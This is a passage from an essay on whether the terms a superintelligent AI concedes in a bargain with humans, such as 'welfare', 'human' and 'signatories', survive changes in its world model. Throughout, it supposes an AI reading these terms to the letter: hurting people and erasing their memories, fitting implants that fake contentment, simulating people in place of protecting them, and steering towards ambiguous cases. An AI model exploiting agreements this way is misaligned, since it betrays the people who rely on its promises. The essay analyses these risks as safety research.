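Hedonism assumes that experiences exist, but a mature science of mind might not include them. It might explain everything people do, including what they say about pain, without any quantity that corresponds to how pain feels. Chemists dropped phlogiston in a similar way. People would still scream when they burned themselves, but on a hedonist reading nobody would have any welfare to preserve. Every outcome would then score the same on H, and the clause would stop influencing the AI.

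A new world model might instead split experience into several things. Pain normally involves a signal of damage, an urge to escape, a memory and a complaint. Doctors can already separate some of these with sedatives. A sedated patient may flinch during a procedure and remember nothing afterwards. If the AI decided that "suffering" referred to the memory, it could hurt people and then make them forget. It could also decide that the word referred to the complaint, and hurt people while preventing them from complaining.

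Desire and objective list theories might survive the loss of experience, if a being that feels nothing can have welfare. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, some respondents thought an artificial system could have welfare without subjective experience, perhaps by having goals or preferences, or by possessing objective goods. Others thought welfare requires experience. If welfare doesn't require experience, the clause would not become empty, but a great deal of software would also have welfare, and only the word "human" would keep the AI focused on people.

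### People as programs

"Human" and "welfare" might keep their meanings longer if their definitions did not depend on physics or biology. Mathematics does not depend on either, so 7 × 9 will still be 63 whatever physicists discover. If a person is a kind of computation, the humans could define "human" in terms of programs, and that definition might survive even if a new theory no longer described the world in terms of atoms or quantum fields.

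*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) is a detailed attempt to build an agent's goals this way. Kosoy and Appel developed the framework mainly to explain how an agent could reason about a universe that contains the agent itself, but they also present it as a way to avoid ontological crises. They reject an approach much like de Blanc's, which would translate each new physics back into the ontology of the agent's values. Their objection is that once an agent has specified such a translation, strange additions to its theory of the world require little extra complexity. The agent might then take seriously the possibility that a constant of physics will double if every paperclip turns red.

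They attach value to computations instead. In outline:

1. List the relevant programs and every possible combination of their results. Each combination is a *computational universe*. In one, 7 × 9 is 63, and in another it is 42. The agent cannot run every program, so it does not know which combination is correct.
2. Take a theory of physics, with whatever states it uses, and form beliefs about physics and programs together. For example, the number on a working calculator's screen depends on the result of the program it runs.
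3. To test whether the universe runs a program, suppose that the program gives one result, then suppose that it gives another, and compare the physical worlds that follow. If the worlds differ, the universe is running the program.
4. Discard the physical states and keep a record of what the physical world reveals about the programs.
5. Give each possible record, together with the programs' results, a *loss*, which is a number the agent tries to make as low as it can.

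The comparison in step 3 can have an uncertain answer. For a program with two possible results, 0 and 1, let P₀(x) and P₁(x) be the probabilities of physical state x given each result. If the agent otherwise knows nothing about which result is correct, the program is running with a probability of at least

½ Σₓ |P₀(x) − P₁(x)|

If a lamp lights up with probability 0.8 when the result is 0 and 0.3 when it is 1, this is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If the lamp is equally likely to light up in both cases, this is zero.

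The theory is "infra-Bayesian" because the agent works with a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them. With only one distribution, nearly every program passes the test for running.

The theory represents a person as a program that describes their brain. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) gives the example of how such a program would respond to a kiss in a thunderstorm. If the state of the universe determines exactly how the program would respond, then that person has been kissed in a thunderstorm.

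When the AI changes its theory of physics, the states in step 2 change, but the record in step 4 keeps the same form, so the loss still applies to it. Kosoy argues in an interview (Filan 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*) that whether the universe consists of strings or quarks need not affect how much an agent likes trees or happy people. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies this framework to quantum physics, where the classical-atoms agent failed, but describes the framework as still somewhat tentative.

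This improves on translating values from one physics to the next, because the loss can be defined without referring to physics. But the AI still has to learn how the physical world depends on programs. Kosoy expects it to begin with many possibilities and narrow them down with evidence, so much of the rebinding now happens in step 2.

### Which programs are running?

The definition settles the question of uploads by stipulation. Kosoy accepts that, for an agent of this kind, a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing. A paperclip maximiser of this kind wants the universe to run simulations that contain paperclips. A bargain in these terms would therefore let the AI dismantle everyone and run them as software. According to Ogren, it also makes no difference in itself whether a person runs in a brain, a supercomputer under Siberia or the agent's own mind. The AI could then keep its promise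 by imagining happy people in enough detail.

Some philosophers would object that a computational definition leaves out part of what a person is, so the AI could run all the agreed programs without preserving anyone. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) compares the mind to a heart, which could be made of titanium and still be a heart if it pumped blood. But what pain does may include acting on hormones and triggering survival instincts, which a program that only processes data would not do. The mathematical theory of computation also does not show that everything a brain does is computable.

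There is also an old dispute about whether physical things run particular programs at all. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) illustrates it with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true", but OR if 0 volts does. *Pancomputationalism* (2025) discusses the broader view that every natural process is a computation. If the AI could choose how to interpret each process, it might interpret the processes in a rock as a thriving civilisation.

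Kosoy and Appel's test partly protects against this. A rock would look the same whatever the program for Anna's brain produced, so the rock is not running Anna. The gate would probably count as running both AND and OR, which seems harmless.

The answer also depends partly on what the agent believes, which is a more awkward problem. Kosoy and Appel show that if a hypothesis assumes a fact about programs, that fact automatically counts as present in the physical world. They reply that once an agent has learned the fact, the agent's own memory is part of the physical world, so the fact may really be there. They leave the matter open, but note that a user and an AI need to be able to agree on it. If the two sides of a bargain held different beliefs, they might disagree about who was alive.

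### Ten versions of Anna

Kosoy denies that the number of copies of a program is well defined. Two servers running the same program in separate rooms look like two copies. The number is less clear if the servers stand side by side, or if one computer calculates every byte twice to catch errors. In the original theory, eighty identical copies count the same as one. This stops the AI from replacing humanity with eight billion identical copies of one contented person, but it also means that destroying one of two identical people does no harm.

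If a person has copies that lead different lives, the parties also need a rule for measuring that person's welfare. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, the original theory counts the life of the best-off copy. Suppose the parties applied the same rule to Anna, and the AI ran ten versions of her, one with a welfare of 90 and nine with a welfare of 10. Her welfare would be 90 under that rule, 18 under a rule that took the average, and 10 under a rule that protected the worst-off version. Ogren's revised theory allows many such rules, so the parties would have to choose one.

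The restriction to the best-off copy came from an odd feature of the original theory called *monotonicity*, which means that the agent can never consider it worse to run more programs. It could value happy lives but could not object to adding a life of torture. This is because a finer description of the universe might always reveal more programs running at a smaller scale. The agent can therefore never be sure that a program is *not* running, and since it prepares for the worst case, it sees no point in trying to stop one from running.

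Ogren removes monotonicity by changing the test so that it can conclude that a program is not running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change and expected it to spoil a useful guarantee of the original theory, that moving to a finer description of the world never undoes a conclusion that a program is running. Ogren acknowledges that the new test lacks a related guarantee, because making the agent's beliefs more precise can bring back possibilities it had excluded. This may be a serious drawback for a clause that has to last through changes in physics. An AI needs the new test to recognise torture as something to prevent, but its conclusions about who is suffering may then be less stable when its model of physics changes. Ogren also says that the theory still lacks any proof of how well such an agent would learn.

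### Good for whom?

After the AI has decided which programs are people and how to count them, it still needs to know what is good for them. The theory leaves this almost entirely open. In the interview, Filan suggests that a kind agent might want the universe to run programs of people enjoying a nice bath and tasty food, and Kosoy adds that it could also value programs that represent a whole society. Kosoy and Appel imagine deriving a fuller account from a "theory of people" implicit in human brains, but do not supply one.

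*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) tries to fill in part of the answer by working out what a physical object wants from what it does. If u is a possible utility function for the object, Bayes' theorem gives

P(u | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | u) P(u)

so the most probable utility functions are those that would explain the behaviour well and were plausible to begin with. The method applies to cellular automata, which are simple grid worlds with fixed rules. No computer could carry it out exactly, and using it in the real world would require complete information about every particle. Somebody would also have to translate it into the laws of our universe first, and redo the translation whenever the AI's account of those laws changed. And because it measures welfare by satisfied preferences, the people counting blades of grass would still score very well.

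## Would a superintelligence keep human concepts anyway?

The wording of an agreed term would matter less if the AI's later world models still contained the concepts the humans had in mind, and there is some reason to hope they would. Having the concept of a dog helps anyone predict what a dog will do, and this should be as true of a superintelligence as of a toddler. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, developed by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, extends this to most everyday concepts. It holds that the physical world has a limited number of good summaries, that most human concepts are among them, and that very different minds will arrive at the same ones.

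*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) offers some everyday evidence that different minds form similar concepts. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could mean. Neural networks contain parts that seem to correspond to concepts people recognise, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. But the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two models can make the same predictions with completely different internal structures. One person might predict what a vending machine will do by understanding its wiring, and another by memorising which button produces which snack. Wentworth and Lorell therefore look for conditions under which a concept in one model must have a counterpart in the other.

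### Two models of a box of gas

Alice and Bob each have a model of the same box of gas. X₁ is the exact state of the molecules in one small region, and X₂ is the exact state of those in another region some way off. Alice's model contains a *latent variable*, a quantity that she does not observe directly but that explains what she does observe. She calls it temperature. Bob's model has a latent variable too, and Alice knows nothing about it. The theorem uses three conditions:

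- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: once someone knows the latent, X₁ gives them no further information about X₂. Bob's latent must meet this condition.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately a natural latent once the gas has settled down. Every region then has the same temperature, so it can be measured in any region, and the chaotic motion of the molecules removes every other connection between distant regions.

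Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be. If Bob's latent didn't determine the temperature, measuring X₁ would reveal it and so give Bob new information about X₂, which mediation rules out. Bob's model may describe the gas in terms of quantum states, or of something no human has thought of, but his latent still determines the temperature.

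Alice's concept must satisfy redundancy if it is to be a function of any latent Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's concept must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Redundancy is also enough, because the proof requires mediation only of Bob's latent. "Above 20°C" would therefore carry over as well as the temperature does, although it leaves much of what the regions have in common unexplained and so is not a natural latent.

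In a bargain, Alice represents the humans and Bob represents the AI after an ontological shift. De Blanc's method searches for the best available map between two ontologies, whereas this theorem identifies concepts for which an exact map must exist. The theorem does not provide that map, and Wentworth and Lorell note that the two sides would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

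### Mostly heads

Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits how far each one falls short. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by m bits and Alice's falls short of redundancy by r bits, someone who knows Bob's latent has at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty left about Alice's.

In the worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias meets mediation exactly, since nothing else connects the two batches. The first batch's majority nearly meets redundancy, since the second batch usually has the same majority. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The bias therefore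 determines that majority to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Following the proof more closely halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch reveals its own majority with no error.

The uncertainty in that average is concentrated in coins that are nearly fair. A thousand flips determine a coin's bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. Carol gave a probability of 6% to that range, where the uncertainty is close to a full bit. A conceded term with the same average error could be clear in 94% of cases and almost completely uncertain in the other 6%. An AI looking for the reading under which it gives up the least would have reason to steer towards those uncertain cases.

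Coarse concepts translate better than fine ones, so the exact bias carries over less well than the majority does. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a LessWrong post from 2026, works through the similar case of a biased die that Alice and Bob each roll many times. Adding Bob's rolls to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however many rolls she already had. After two long runs, Alice and Bob can agree almost perfectly that the die favours sixes, while each one's rolls still add information about how much.

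Perfectly natural latents are also fragile. Suppose Alice receives one bit and Bob receives a copy of it, except that 1% of the time a fresh coin toss replaces Bob's bit. The two bits still share 0.955 bits of information, but as *two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains, Alice and Bob can no longer both read off any informative fact with certainty.

The later post gives an exact account of what gets lost. Let a be what Bob's evidence would still teach Alice about a concept, and b what hers would still teach him. Then

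a + b = (c − s) + m

where c is the information the concept carries about both sets of evidence, s is the information they share, and m is the part of their agreement that the concept leaves unexplained. If noise flips a shared bit 10% of the time, s is 0.531, and the simplest concept that explains all the agreement has a c of 0.873. The difference is 0.342 bits, or 0.171 on each side. Humans and an AI who watched the same world through different instruments would be in a similar position. Each side's version of a shared concept would include a little that the other side could not see.

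### When the AI knows more

Agreement on observables is the condition most likely to fail, because a superintelligence would predict many things better than humans do. But the two agents only need to agree on the evidence that bears on the term. According to the discussion under *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, they can learn from different sources and disagree about everything else. An AI that detects particles unknown to humans could still share the human concept of a tide.

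Two agents that nearly agree on the relevant evidence may still not share concepts. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell imagine a cable that carries a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works and its output matches its input. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and outputs unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in a quadrillion. Their forecasts differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is tiny for a million-bit message. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire message, while Bob's is empty.

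Some readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper with a clever experiment can settle which of two theories of the brain is right, and researchers who read it should then change the concepts they use. That is fair, but a term agreed with a superintelligence has to keep its meaning through discoveries of that kind. Wentworth and Lorell later added a partial fix, a way of building latents that change less when the forecasts differ slightly. They describe its guarantee as mediocre because it weakens as the number of variables grows.

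Even if humans and an AI agree on all the evidence, they can preserve the wrong concept. Suppose humans judge each other's welfare by face and voice. Both reveal a person's mood, and once someone knows the mood, seeing the face tells them little more about the voice. Mood is then close to a natural latent, and an AI that can explain why faces and voices match must have some version of it. But the AI can also observe neurons. If it gave everyone an implant that made them smile and speak cheerfully while they suffered, faces and voices would still match, and the latent would still indicate contentment. The humans' concept would have been translated perfectly, but it would describe how people look and sound rather than their welfare.

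The AI could also act in ways that make a latent stop being natural. If someone puts a wall across the box of gas and heats one side, the box no longer has a single temperature. The theorem concerns Alice and Bob's shared predictions about how the gas normally behaves. Humans and an AI might agree about how the world behaves when nobody can rearrange it atom by atom, but that agreement would not cover a world that the AI has started to rearrange this way. These applications to bargaining are inferences, since Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss conceded terms.

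### Knowing a concept and caring about it

Bob may not use the temperature even if it is a function of his latent. If his latent is the position and speed of every molecule, it determines both the temperature and the number of molecules moving left, but he may never calculate either. Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect that he would use the temperature. A natural latent is the smallest summary that meets the mediation condition, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel will often end up using it. This pressure should ease as an AI's capacity grows, but even a superintelligence would probably not track every molecule of something it could sum up in one number.

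Using a concept is also different from valuing what it describes. An anthropologist can learn which foods a religion forbids and go on eating them. Similarly, the language models that handed over one pencil had learned what "some" meant. According to *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an AI that is to pursue human values has to connect its own goals to the relevant concepts, not just keep track of "quoted human concepts". An AI that deals with people needs a good model of what they mean by "welfare" to predict what they will do, whether or not its utility function refers to welfare.

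Shared concepts would help most with an AI that has sincerely modified its goals. If its score for the conceded term depends on a natural latent, its next world model will probably contain that latent too, and rebinding the term means finding it in the new model. An AI that keeps promises only to the letter could understand clearly what the humans meant and still choose a less demanding reading.

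### Do today's models share concepts?

We can partly test this hope on neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called its *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

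*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) examined the main evidence that AI models come to represent the world in similar ways as they become more capable. That evidence came from Huh and colleagues, who used 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented most similarly. They then used a language model to find the ten captions most similar to that image's caption, and counted how many of these belonged to the ten images the vision model had picked. With one typical pair of models, an average of 1.35 out of ten matched, compared with about 0.1 by chance. They also found that more capable language models matched the vision model better.

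When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million images instead of 1,024, the overlap fell from 1.35 out of ten to 0.08. In a small collection, the closest match for a picture of a car may be any other car, so the two models agree. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They also report that the improvement with more capable language models has levelled off.

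Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 1,024, so at least part of the fall comes from the test requiring finer agreement. They are right, but pairs of models that work with the same kind of data passed the finer test. A bargain needs fine agreement too, because erosion happens among cases that the old vocabulary lumped together. For example, two models that agree on what a city is may still disagree on whether an exact copy of Venice is Venice.

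A second dispute is whether models agree on how similar things are, or only on which things are most similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can look alike by chance. Representations with more numbers produce higher similarity scores even when they are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which raises the scores of networks with more layers. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their captions, measured how much similarity remained, and counted only similarity above that level. The apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were near each other, but they did not agree on how near those items were.

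Shi and colleagues think this correction may go too far. For one family of language models, it turned a rising trend into a falling one. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the corrected trend kept its original direction, so they regard convergence in overall structure as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) had reported some such convergence in the network of links that joins all the items with the shortest total length. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two models shared simply joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

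Distances would matter a great deal to a modified AI, because its utility function has to assign a value to each outcome. Knowing that a copy of Venice resembles Venice more than a car park does is not enough to determine whether the copy should get 90 points or 10.

### Whose world are they converging on?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. Critics of the stronger claims suggest that the models are converging on the human view of the world. Vision models learn from photographs of what people thought worth photographing, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same things. A vision model and a language model that share a concept of a car may therefore have learned only what people's photographs and descriptions of cars have in common.

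Similar design could also account for some of the resemblance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the trained models scored 0.612 and untrained models with random parameters scored 0.864, so training had made the models less alike. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data. Gröger and colleagues found that large networks can inflate scores on this scale, so the exact figures deserve some caution. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic worry that two sets of numbers can correlate without representing the same thing. It suggests looking at what the representations do when a system carries out a task.

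The critics also argue from physics that nature may have no single preferred set of concepts. Ray optics treats light as straight lines, and it predicts infinite brightness along the curve of light at the bottom of a sunlit cup. Wave optics removes the infinity and adds fine fringes, whose overall pattern still follows the rays. Neither vocabulary is ideal on its own. If physics is a patchwork of theories that each suit a certain scale, a mind that worked mostly at another scale might have little use for the concepts of cars, people or planets. Even temperature depends on a choice of scale. Over a trillionth of a second, or between molecules that are almost touching, it no longer explains everything two regions have in common.

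That last point is directly relevant to the theorem, which assumes that Alice and Bob divide the evidence into the same parts. The critics also point out that light has a temperature but contains no molecules, so temperature cannot always be the average energy of molecules. This example seems less damaging, because a natural latent only has to be recoverable from each part of the system in question. It can consist of different things in different systems.

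Defenders of convergence can reply that models agree only narrowly because they learn from narrow data. If a model learned from satellite images, medical scans, protein structures and everything else, its concepts should fit more of the world, and other models with equally wide data should come to share them. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, provide some evidence for this beyond everyday photographs and text. They compared 59 models, most of them scientific, that take in molecules, materials and proteins in different forms, such as strings of chemical symbols or the positions of atoms. The better a model predicted the energy of a material, the more its representations resembled those of the best model.

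When Edamadaka and colleagues gave the models structures very unlike those they had learned from, nearly all of the models produced similar representations that contained little information. Models can therefore have similar representations either because they learned the same thing or because they learned very little, as with the language models that had random parameters. A superintelligence should handle unfamiliar cases far better than these systems do, but the study gives no reason to expect models that agree on familiar inputs to agree in useful detail on inputs that none of them has seen.

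The critics would add that the wider data still reflect human choices. People designed the satellites and scanners, chose where to point them, and wrote the simulations that many of the scientific models learned from. A superintelligence could build its own instruments and run its own experiments, so the convergence seen so far may be a poor guide to its concepts.

However it gathers its data, an AI has a practical reason to keep a good concept of people for as long as it needs to predict them, which is roughly as long as they can affect its plans. Mohseni's model assumes that human leverage shrinks as the AI grows more capable. If so, the AI's reason to keep human concepts would weaken too.

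### Which terms would carry over?

The theorem's conditions provide a way to rank some terms that a bargain might contain, from most to least likely to carry over. The ranking is an untested inference.

| Term | Does each part of the evidence reveal it? | Would humans and the AI predict the same evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's mass | Yes. A falling apple and the Moon's orbit give values within about 1% of each other | Almost entirely |
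| Sunlight reaching Earth | Yes. Two satellites above the atmosphere measure nearly the same amount | Almost entirely |
| Human, as a biological species | Yes. A cell from any one person is enough | For people alive now, but not for beings the AI could make |
| Average human welfare | Roughly. Two large random samples have similar averages, given an agreed measure | In part |
| One person's welfare | No. A brain scan, a diary and a doctor's report can each miss what the others show | In part |
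| Earth as it would be without the AI | No. Nobody can observe that world | No |

The table's order is nearly the reverse of how much people care about each item. Earth's mass comes first, though it would be the same if everything on the surface died. The last row is a serious problem for "leave Earth alone", because several formal definitions of "alone" compare the real world with one in which the AI did nothing. A ban on machines inside the Moon's orbit would work much better, because radar and telescopes could each reveal a breach.

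Average welfare does surprisingly well because it works like Carol's coin. Two random samples of a million people should have almost the same average welfare, just as two batches of flips usually have the same majority. But you can't learn much about any one person from an average, and somebody still has to choose how to measure welfare. The AI could also treat groups differently. If it made people on one continent happy and people on another miserable, samples from the two continents would no longer match, and whether human welfare had gone up or down would depend on how the AI combined them.

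One person's welfare may need more than one natural latent. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that most everyday concepts combine several latents, each natural under different conditions, and the mathematics for such combinations is unfinished. "Human" is simpler as long as it means the species. Any human cell reveals the genome that people share, and once that is known, one person's cells reveal little about an unrelated person's. An AI with an entirely new biology should still be able to tell that a cell came from a human. It would also identify a cell as human if it came from a living body with no working cortex.

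## Can a term refer to what the humans meant instead of defining it?

Any description of what to protect may also fit something nobody wanted. A description based on human cells, for example, would cover a living body with no working cortex, which few people who asked an AI to protect humans would have had in mind. Instead of describing what to protect, the humans could have the AI promise to protect "welfare, in whatever sense the signatories meant it" or "whatever they would approve of on reflection". A phrase like this is a *pointer*, which specifies where to find the meaning without stating it. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines indirect normativity as the attempt to specify an AI's values in this way, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions.

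### Water before chemistry

Ordinary words often seem to work as pointers. Nobody in 1750 knew that water was H₂O, but in the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that the word "water" had already referred to H₂O then. People used it for the stuff in rivers and wells and for anything else of the same kind, whatever that kind turned out to be. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. A traveller from 1750 who called that liquid water would have been wrong, though no test known at the time could have shown it.

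On this account, the chemists who found that water is H₂O discovered what people had been talking about, and the word "water" kept its meaning. If "welfare" works the same way, an AI with a new ontology would need to discover what the word refers to rather than decide it.

But welfare may have no single hidden nature. In 1863, the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that jade was two different minerals, and jewellers went on using the word for both. A weed is any plant that a gardener does not want, so weeds share no hidden nature that dissection could reveal.

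Even if all examples of welfare share a single hidden nature, it could mislead the AI. Suppose the brains of people whose lives are going well all show the same pattern of activity. The AI might conclude that welfare *is* that pattern, and produce it in people floating in tanks. Pointing to water and saying "the same kind as this" works because the similarity people care about is the chemistry that explains how water behaves. With welfare, people disagree about which similarities matter, as the rival theories of welfare show.

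*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, considers an AI that thinks in terms of quarks. Humans might tell it that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle, and have it search for a pattern of quarks that fits this description. A few facts could be enough to single out diamond, and everything else humans know about diamonds would then confirm the match. But the search might find a rule that predicts whether a human would *believe* something is a diamond after looking at it. That rule fits the same facts but also counts a convincing fake as a diamond.

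The report shows how this could happen in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The people there see only the number of live cells in each large block, and they name the moving objects they infer from these counts. The AI has to specify an object cell by cell to translate its name correctly, but it needs only the people's rules of thumb to imitate them. As the objects get larger, the cell-by-cell description grows faster than the rules of thumb, so a search that favours short programs may select imitation. If this happened with a bargain, the AI would take "welfare" to mean whatever looked like welfare to the signatories.

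The example of weeds suggests that the hidden nature may lie in the gardener instead of the plant. *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* treats a person's morality as a compact specification, not a list of verdicts. A very short program can write about 4.6 × 10¹⁴³⁹ ones before it stops, which nobody could tell from a glance at the code. People can be just as wrong about what their own standards imply, perhaps because they are confused about consciousness. "Welfare" could then have a hidden nature after all, which would be the signatories' own standard, fully worked out. Researchers have proposed several ways for an AI to work out that standard.

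### Coherent extrapolated volition

The oldest of these proposals comes from Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, and his *volition* is box B. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In outline, the AI would:

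1. Model the mind of every living person.
2. Predict how their wishes would change if they learned the facts, thought for longer, discussed things with each other and became more like the people they want to be.
3. Estimate how far to trust the prediction. It is less trustworthy if the wishes are unpredictable (*spread*), if they contradict each other (*muddle*), or if they would be hard to explain to the person today (*distance*).
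4. Act where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and leave other matters open.
5. Ask whether the extrapolated people would prefer a different procedure, and switch to it if so.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not only on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

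In a bargain, the parties would fix the list of people and the first version of the procedure when they signed, and leave the AI to work out the rest. A change in physical theory is not supposed to matter, because the extrapolated people would know the new physics too. Yudkowsky gives an example of a wish that persists after the beliefs behind it turn out to be false. Fred comes from an island where people believe in celestial beings of pure energy, and he hopes to become one so that he will never hate anyone. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger even after he learns that these beings are a myth.

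Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* warns that phrases such as "know more" and "extrapolate a human" are themselves complicated and value-laden. In a bargain, they would also be conceded terms, so the AI would have to rebind them too when its world model changed.

### One brain and an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) replaced such phrases with mathematics. He did not think the resulting goal solved the problem of controlling AI, but to his knowledge it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to something terrible.

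The definition uses H, a mathematical model of one person's brain chosen to fit a set of brain scans, and T, an idealised computer with unlimited memory and time. It describes what would happen if H could use T. The simulated person might create pleasant surroundings, simulate some colleagues and think for centuries, then output a number. The AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible. The AI can influence the number because the simulated people could use T to simulate worlds like ours and base the number on what the AI does there.

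Nobody has to compute the result of this definition. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the definition to "the number of primes below 2^(2¹⁰⁰)", which is exact but far too large to calculate. The AI can still reason about the number the definition produces, and it doesn't need to know that number to suspect that torturing people would lower it.

The parties would fix the brain scans and the computer's specification when they signed. These determine the number, just as 7 × 9 determines 63, so no discovery in physics could change how the definition scores a given course of action. The AI would only learn more about how to earn a high score.

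*Formalizing value extrapolation* is Christiano's summary of the idea. In the discussion under it, one reader described the idea as a trade in which each side can give the other what it wants. The AI has power over our world but cares only about a number determined by people in a hypothetical world, and those people care about our world.

A precise definition can still be useless to the AI. In one objection, the brain scans are replaced with a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents. The definition could still pick out the same number by specifying a search for the matching scans. Humans would still expect torture to lower that number, but the AI could not work this out from the definition. One reply was that the AI could borrow the models humans use to predict each other, or ask them. The objection seems stronger against a weak AI than against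 a superintelligence, which would probably already have good models of people.

### Questions nobody asked

The question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, starts with a real person on a real day:

1. Before the AI starts, a computer generates a long random file, called the question.
2. A person opens the file, thinks for a day and saves a reply, called the answer.
3. The AI starts. Its goal depends on what the answer *would have been* if the question file had contained something else, such as a request for a way to score the AI's actions.
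4. Each imagined answer can serve as the next imagined question, so the person can pass notes to another version of the same day. The chain ends when an answer contains a formula for the score.

The real question is meaningless and serves only to mark a place in the world that the AI can find again. Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, describe that search mathematically without assuming any particular physics. They consider every universe that a computer could simulate and give simpler ones more weight. In each universe, they look for a pair of programs. One separates the question file from the rest of the universe's state, and the other rebuilds the universe with a different file in its place. The altered universe then runs forward until a similar search finds the answer.

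Someone could try to cheat by writing a program that "finds" the file in a rock, but the program would have to contain the file, and Leake and Persson penalise long programs. Under one weighting they suggest, each extra bit divides a program's weight by four, so a built-in copy of a 1,000-bit random file would divide it by about 10⁶⁰².

When they signed, the parties would fix the files and the day the person wrote the answer. The AI would later work out what the person would have written in reply to other questions. A new theory of matter should change only which pair of programs finds the file. Supporters consider a file a better target than a diamond, because the AI can recognise a pattern of bits without deciding what it is made of. They have to assume that a computer could simulate the true physics. If no computer could, QACI might point to nothing, or only to universes that do not exist,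 as happened with the classical-atoms agent.

### Finding the signatories again

All these proposals refer to humans or to something that humans left behind. Arbital explains how an AI that takes unclear cases to its programmers could lose track of who the programmers are. If its goals describe programmers as made of carbon atoms and its new world model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. An AI that has to protect "whatever the signatories meant" must also find the signatories, and then work out what "meant" refers to. A rule for finding them would contain terms with the same problem, and so on without end.

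One option is to identify people by what they caused. Arbital suggests defining the programmers as the agents who caused the AI's code to be as it is. A bargain could define the human signatories as the agents who caused its text to be as it is. This definition should survive a change in the AI's model of physics if the new model still includes causes. But it might also cover the AI, which helped to negotiate the text and may have drafted some of it. The parties would need to exclude the AI by name, which is easier than defining a human, since an AI should be able to keep track of itself.

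A better reply is that "signatory" is much easier to rebind than "human". The AI can keep making new borderline humans, but nobody can add signatories after the signing. The signatories are a known group of people, none of them uploads, so the AI needs only a rough description that picks out the right individuals. It doesn't have to settle what else might count as a person. This seems to stop the regress for "signatories", but not for "meant" or "would approve", because the AI still has to decide which processes in a signatory's brain count as judgement and which count as tiredness or a slip of the tongue.

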